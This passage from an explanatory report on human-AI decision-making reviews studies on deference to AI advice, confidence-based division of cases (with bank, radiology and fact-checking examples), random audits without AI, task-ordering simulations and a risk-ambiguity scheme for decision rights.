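Shi and colleagues tried harder to prevent deference to the AI. They showed people up to three candidate answers in random order and hid the AI's confidence. With this help, the majority answer of three people was right 61.7% of the time, compared with 62.5% without it. On questions that the AI got wrong when it worked alone, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. In one set of questions about deception, the AI's top answer was sometimes wrong while another answer on the list was right. In those cases, people who chose from the list picked the right answer only 11% of the time.

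The same method raised accuracy by over 30 points on questions about bias but lowered it by 26 on factual ones. The comparison was observational, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. Both studies presented likely answers with reasons, and neither had one AI argue for each side of a decision, such as whether to approve a loan. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) proposes a framework for assigning roles to AI, including an "adversarial" role in some tasks, but does not test it.

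### Assigning whole cases

The bank could also divide the applications so that the software decides some, officers decide others, and few involve both. The radiology experiment supports this idea. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but showing them its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. Seeing the predictions helped when the AI was confident and did harm when it was uncertain. Giving radiologists the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve their diagnoses.

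Agarwal and colleagues attribute the disappointing result to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading although both came from the same X-ray. The second mistake is the double counting that the recruiter risked with her work-sample test. Because of these mistakes, it was best to assign most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone. If radiologists had combined the information correctly, it would have been best to assign many more cases to a radiologist with AI.

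"Correct" here means close to the combined opinion of five experienced radiologists, since most of these conditions have no definitive test. The AI was an older image classifier. A better one would probably handle more of the cases, but the double counting would remain wherever people and AI read the same image.

The fact-checking study gives a rule for dividing the cases. Let $x$ be the AI's probability that a statement is true, and $V(x)$ the chance that a person who sees this probability classifies the statement correctly. If the AI's probabilities are accurate, the AI alone is right with probability $\max\{x, 1-x\}$. The organisation should automate whenever

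$$\max\{x,\, 1-x\} > V(x).$$

If the AI is 95% confident and people who see that figure are right 88% of the time, the AI should decide. If it is 60% confident and people are right 70% of the time, a person should decide.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated $V$ in one experiment, used it to predict the accuracy of five policies, and then tested all five. Every prediction was within 1.6 points of the result. The best policy automated the cases where the AI was confident and gave people the rest along with the AI's assessment. Leaving out the assessment made no detectable difference, so almost all the benefit came from dividing the cases between people and the AI. Asking people for their own estimates and feeding them into a formula would have added little.

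When people had to make every decision, however, showing them the AI's assessment clearly worked better than showing them nothing, and a simple three-level signal worked about as well as an exact probability. A bank that must keep an officer in every decision therefore shouldn't conclude that she would decide better without the software.

Dividing cases between people and the AI by the AI's confidence works only if its probabilities are accurate. Fact-checkers can test those probabilities against known answers, but a bank can check only the loans it made. If the economy changes and the AI still reports 95% confidence while being right 80% of the time, nobody will review its mistakes, because high-confidence cases are left to the AI.

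### Auditing a sample without AI

A random audit, in which officers decide some applications without seeing the software's output, would give the bank some protection. Suppose the bank processes 10,000 applications a year and audits 500 of them. If officers are right 80% of the time alone and 90% with advice, the audit causes about 50 extra mistakes a year. But the bank learns how well its officers judge alone and whether their skill is declining. It also gets repayment records for people whom the software would have refused and the officers approved. Officers can't be blamed for ignoring a recommendation they haven't seen, so these records are less distorted than those from ordinary overrides.

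The officers' refusals would still leave gaps in those records. Even with 500 known outcomes, the margin of error on an 80% success rate would be about 3.5 percentage points.

Unaided decisions are also the main input for McLaughlin and Spiess's rule about when to advise. They applied the rule to the control group in their hiring experiment. When they assumed that people mostly comply when they would otherwise be wrong, the rule reproduced the most successful system. With a weaker assumption, it reproduced the merely predictive one. They could not tell from the unaided decisions alone which assumption was right, so a bank would have to vary its advice as well as withhold it. McLaughlin and Spiess did not test a regular audit inside an organisation, so their results support the value of the data but not any particular gain from auditing.

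### Whether the person or the AI should start

A person and an AI often build on each other's work, as when an analyst frames a question and a model extends the analysis. Sen and Jakkaraju (2025), in *When Should AI Follow?*, simulated such work as a chain of steps that either succeed (1) or fail (0). Each step succeeds if the average of an agent's most recent results is at least 0.5, so both success and failure tend to continue.

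The simulated person and AI differ only in their memory. The person gives recent results more weight, while the AI weights all results equally. Suppose the last four results, from oldest to newest, were 1, 1, 0 and 0. The AI's average is 0.5, so its next step succeeds. The person's weights are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so her average is (1 + 2)/10 = 0.3 and her next step fails. Her good and bad runs both end sooner than the AI's.

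The best arrangement depends on the structure of the task:

- When the two work separately, they do best if the AI's chain is about five times as long as the person's and her steps depend on only a few earlier ones.
- When the AI goes first, the person inherits some of its results. The more she inherits, the smaller the gain, because she mostly uses the last few.
- When the person goes first and does well, the AI preserves her good start, and the pair achieve the highest scores in the simulation.
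- When the person goes first and does badly, the AI preserves her failures. An AI that ignores the past and acts at random does slightly better.

Sen and Jakkaraju conclude that AI should follow a capable person, contrary to the common practice of having AI generate options for people to select. Much of this conclusion follows from their assumptions. They select the runs in which the person began well, but do not describe a matching selection of runs in which the AI began well. An agent that continues whatever it inherits will do best after a good start. Neither agent gets better at judging the options, which is the main thing we would want a real reviewer to do.

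They also tested the idea on 33,860 company mergers and acquisitions, predicting how share prices would react to each announcement. In the expert-first version, a person chose variables from established theory and software refined the model. In the machine-first version, software searched all the variables and their combinations, and a statistical filter replaced the manager who would select from its output. Both versions did worse than simply predicting the past average, the expert-first models by 0.17% on average and the machine-first model by 0.19%. Nine of the ten expert-first models beat the machine-first one, but only three of these comparisons were statistically significant.

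This weakly supports asking a recruiter to write down her criteria before the system ranks anyone. The criteria would at least give her something to compare the ranking with, but they might not stop her from changing her mind. In the farming-cooperative trial, most analysts who had first stated a preference gave it up when the agent disagreed.

### Dividing decision rights by ambiguity and risk

Managers also need a rule for deciding which arrangement to use where. Researchers at MIT's Center for Information Systems Research propose one in MIT CISR's *Designing Decision Rights for AI* (2026). They sort decisions by ambiguity, meaning how far the data leave room for several reasonable answers, and by risk, meaning how much harm a mistake would do and how hard it would be to reverse. The examples come from One NZ, a New Zealand telecoms company:

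| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Low ambiguity** | Routine: automate, as in selecting customers for a campaign | Consequential: automate within set limits while people handle exceptions, as in upgrading a customer's plan |
| **High ambiguity** | Exploratory: people experiment with AI, as in developing campaign ideas | Strategic: people lead and AI analyses, as in balancing network demand and capacity |

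The scheme also divides each decision into framing the problem, acting on it and learning from the result. In a routine decision, people frame the problem in advance and AI does most of the rest. In a strategic one, senior managers keep control of the framing and learning, while AI gathers information and suggests options. Dividing decisions this way is more useful than asking only who gives final approval, because someone also has to be responsible for defining success.

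The scheme is based on 30 interviews with executives at nine companies, and the researchers did not test whether firms that use it make better decisions. A company that uses it should assess the risk of a rule that is applied repeatedly, such as the one behind a shortlist, as well as the risk of a single case. The farming-cooperative trial showed that calling an ambiguous decision "human-led" does not ensure that a human leads it.

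### If a person makes the decision less accurate

An organisation should remove the person from a decision when the AI is better alone, provided that accuracy is all that matters and the organisation can measure it. In the hotel-review experiment, involving people led to four more errors per hundred reviews than the AI made by itself. If those were medical diagnoses, it would be hard to justify the extra errors on the grounds that a human was involved.

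One reply is that an AI can be more accurate on average and still make errors that only people catch. Shi and colleagues found that the majority answer of three unaided people was right and Anthropic's Sonnet model wrong on 12.7% of questions, while the reverse was true on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which to believe would have been right 78.0% of the time, compared with 65.3% for the AI alone. People's errors also overlapped less with an AI's than two AIs' errors did with each other, so a second model would not fully replace people. However, the researchers chose tasks on which AI made many mistakes, so the share of questions that only people got right would be smaller on easier work.

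When a person and the AI disagree, nobody can always tell which is right. Disagreements made up 28.2% of questions, and the AI was right on 55% of them (15.5/28.2). Whoever settles them must be right more than 55% of the time to do better than the AI alone, so choosing at random would do worse. People also need to form their own view before they see the AI's answer. On unsafe plans, unaided people were right 89.7% of the time, but only 81.2% of the time with a list of AI answers. An organisation that wants people to catch errors should therefore record their view first and focus its effort on investigating disagreements.

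Involving people can also help the organisation learn. Most experiments measure performance over a single session, so they miss the value of having staff who can still do the work, or repair the model, in three years. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes specialists in predictive maintenance who interpret AI output together, change how they work and refine the system's rules. A re-analysis of the 2024 data, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), suggests that people and AI perform better together when people find out how their decisions turned out. Although this is an association across studies and not a direct test, it suggests that an officer who only approves recommendations and never hears what happened to the loans contributes little to learning. Regular audits and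 feedback would help the organisation learn more than having her sign every file.

Legitimacy is a separate reason for human judgement, because a refused applicant may be owed a hearing even if the software was right. The evidence on what people will accept is thin. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, asked 121 people whether they would use any of three AI advisers for everyday dilemmas. They rejected all three in 12% of cases when the AI would only give advice, and in 38% when it would act for them. They were deciding what to delegate in their own lives, whereas a loan applicant has no say in what the bank delegates.

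The bank could offer hearings without involving a person in every decision. It could let the software decide the cases it handles best and give any refused applicant who objects a review by an officer with the time and authority to change the result. The officer would need to hear the applicant's side before seeing the software's reasons. Any loss of accuracy would be limited to the cases she reviews, and she might learn something from the applicant that was never in the file.
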